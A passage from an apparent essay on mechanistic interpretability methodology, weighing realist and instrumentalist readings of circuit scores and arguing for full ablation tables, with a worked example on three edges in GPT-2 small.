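*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the same search method and changed the tokens, while Mahale changed the search method. A mechanism could easily be stable in the first test and look different in the second.

### Realists and instrumentalists

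*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of scientific realism, because the field aims to discover the one true algorithm behind a behaviour. For a realist, a high score is evidence that a circuit is part of that algorithm, since a random set of edges of the same size rarely scores as well. The evidence is stronger if the score stays high with other baselines and rephrased prompts, because a circuit that scored well by accident in one experiment would probably fail in another. A realist can also accept two circuits that both score highly, since a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task.

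An instrumentalist judges an explanation by what it helps us predict and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours this approach and treats explanations as simplified models built to answer a stated set of questions. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations need not be a problem for an instrumentalist. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

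For the instrumentalist, the 70 percent threshold is a convention, because nothing changes in the network when a score passes from 69 to 70. The score also depends on the size of the margin. If two groups of neurons can each lower the margin by 3 logits, each explains 150 percent of a margin of 2 but only 38 percent of a margin of 8. Yavuz saw this pattern in questions where separate groups could each change the model's preference, which were 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results.

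Whether a circuit passes can depend on how it is tested. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept all the outgoing connections of the selected components instead of only the selected edges.

The instrumentalist is right about the threshold, but the realist's argument doesn't depend on one. A score can raise our confidence in a circuit by degrees, and its stability should matter more than its height. When two circuits score equally well, researchers need an experiment whose result would differ depending on which circuit is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions for this reason.

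Neither side needs a circuit to show that the capability exists. GPT-2 small almost always preferred the right name on Wang and colleagues' prompts, so it could do the task on those prompts regardless of any circuit's score. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that capability tests usually concern a whole system, including the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, whereas mechanistic explanations concern the model.

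A low score may only mean that the computation is spread over more components than the circuit contains. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which discusses linguistic structure in people and language models, argues that a pattern can be real and explanatory without corresponding neatly to any single mechanism. A circuit is more useful as evidence of how the model does the task. The three-edge circuit, for example, should fail on prompts where counting names gives the wrong answer, and we can test whether the full model fails there too.

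### Reporting the whole table

When only a few components are under study, researchers can report the result for every selection. Chen and colleagues did this for the same three edges, removing them from the full model while leaving everything else running:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| First | 99.9% |
| Second | 99.9% |
| Third | 99.8% |
| Second and third | 31.6% |
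| First and third | 31.4% |
| First and second | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Any two of the edges are enough to produce nearly the full effect of 68.8 percentage points. The first edge's Shapley value is 23.0 points, a third of that total. But the edge never adds close to 23 points. It adds about 68 when exactly one of the others is running, and less than half a point otherwise. Its smallest and largest effects, 0.1 and 68.6 points, would be more informative than its share.

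An interaction term also has to specify which other edges are present. The interaction between the first two edges is 68.0 points when the third is missing and −68.5 when it is present, so they are synergistic in the first case and redundant in the second. Averaging the two values would give almost zero.

The table also shows that almost all the damage comes from the second cut. This is puzzling because the three edges form a single path, so cutting any one of them should already stop a signal that travels along it. Reporting three equal shares would have hidden the effect of the second cut.

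Complete tables are practical for slightly larger groups too. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons for each two-step question. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84 to 90 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction large enough to detect. In a case like this, a list of the separate effects and the few detectable interactions conveys most of what is in the table.

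When a group of neurons changes an answer, Yavuz recommends also reporting the effect of giving those neurons values from other questions, the sizes of the smaller groups that would have been enough to change the answer, and the original margin. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest such group had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.
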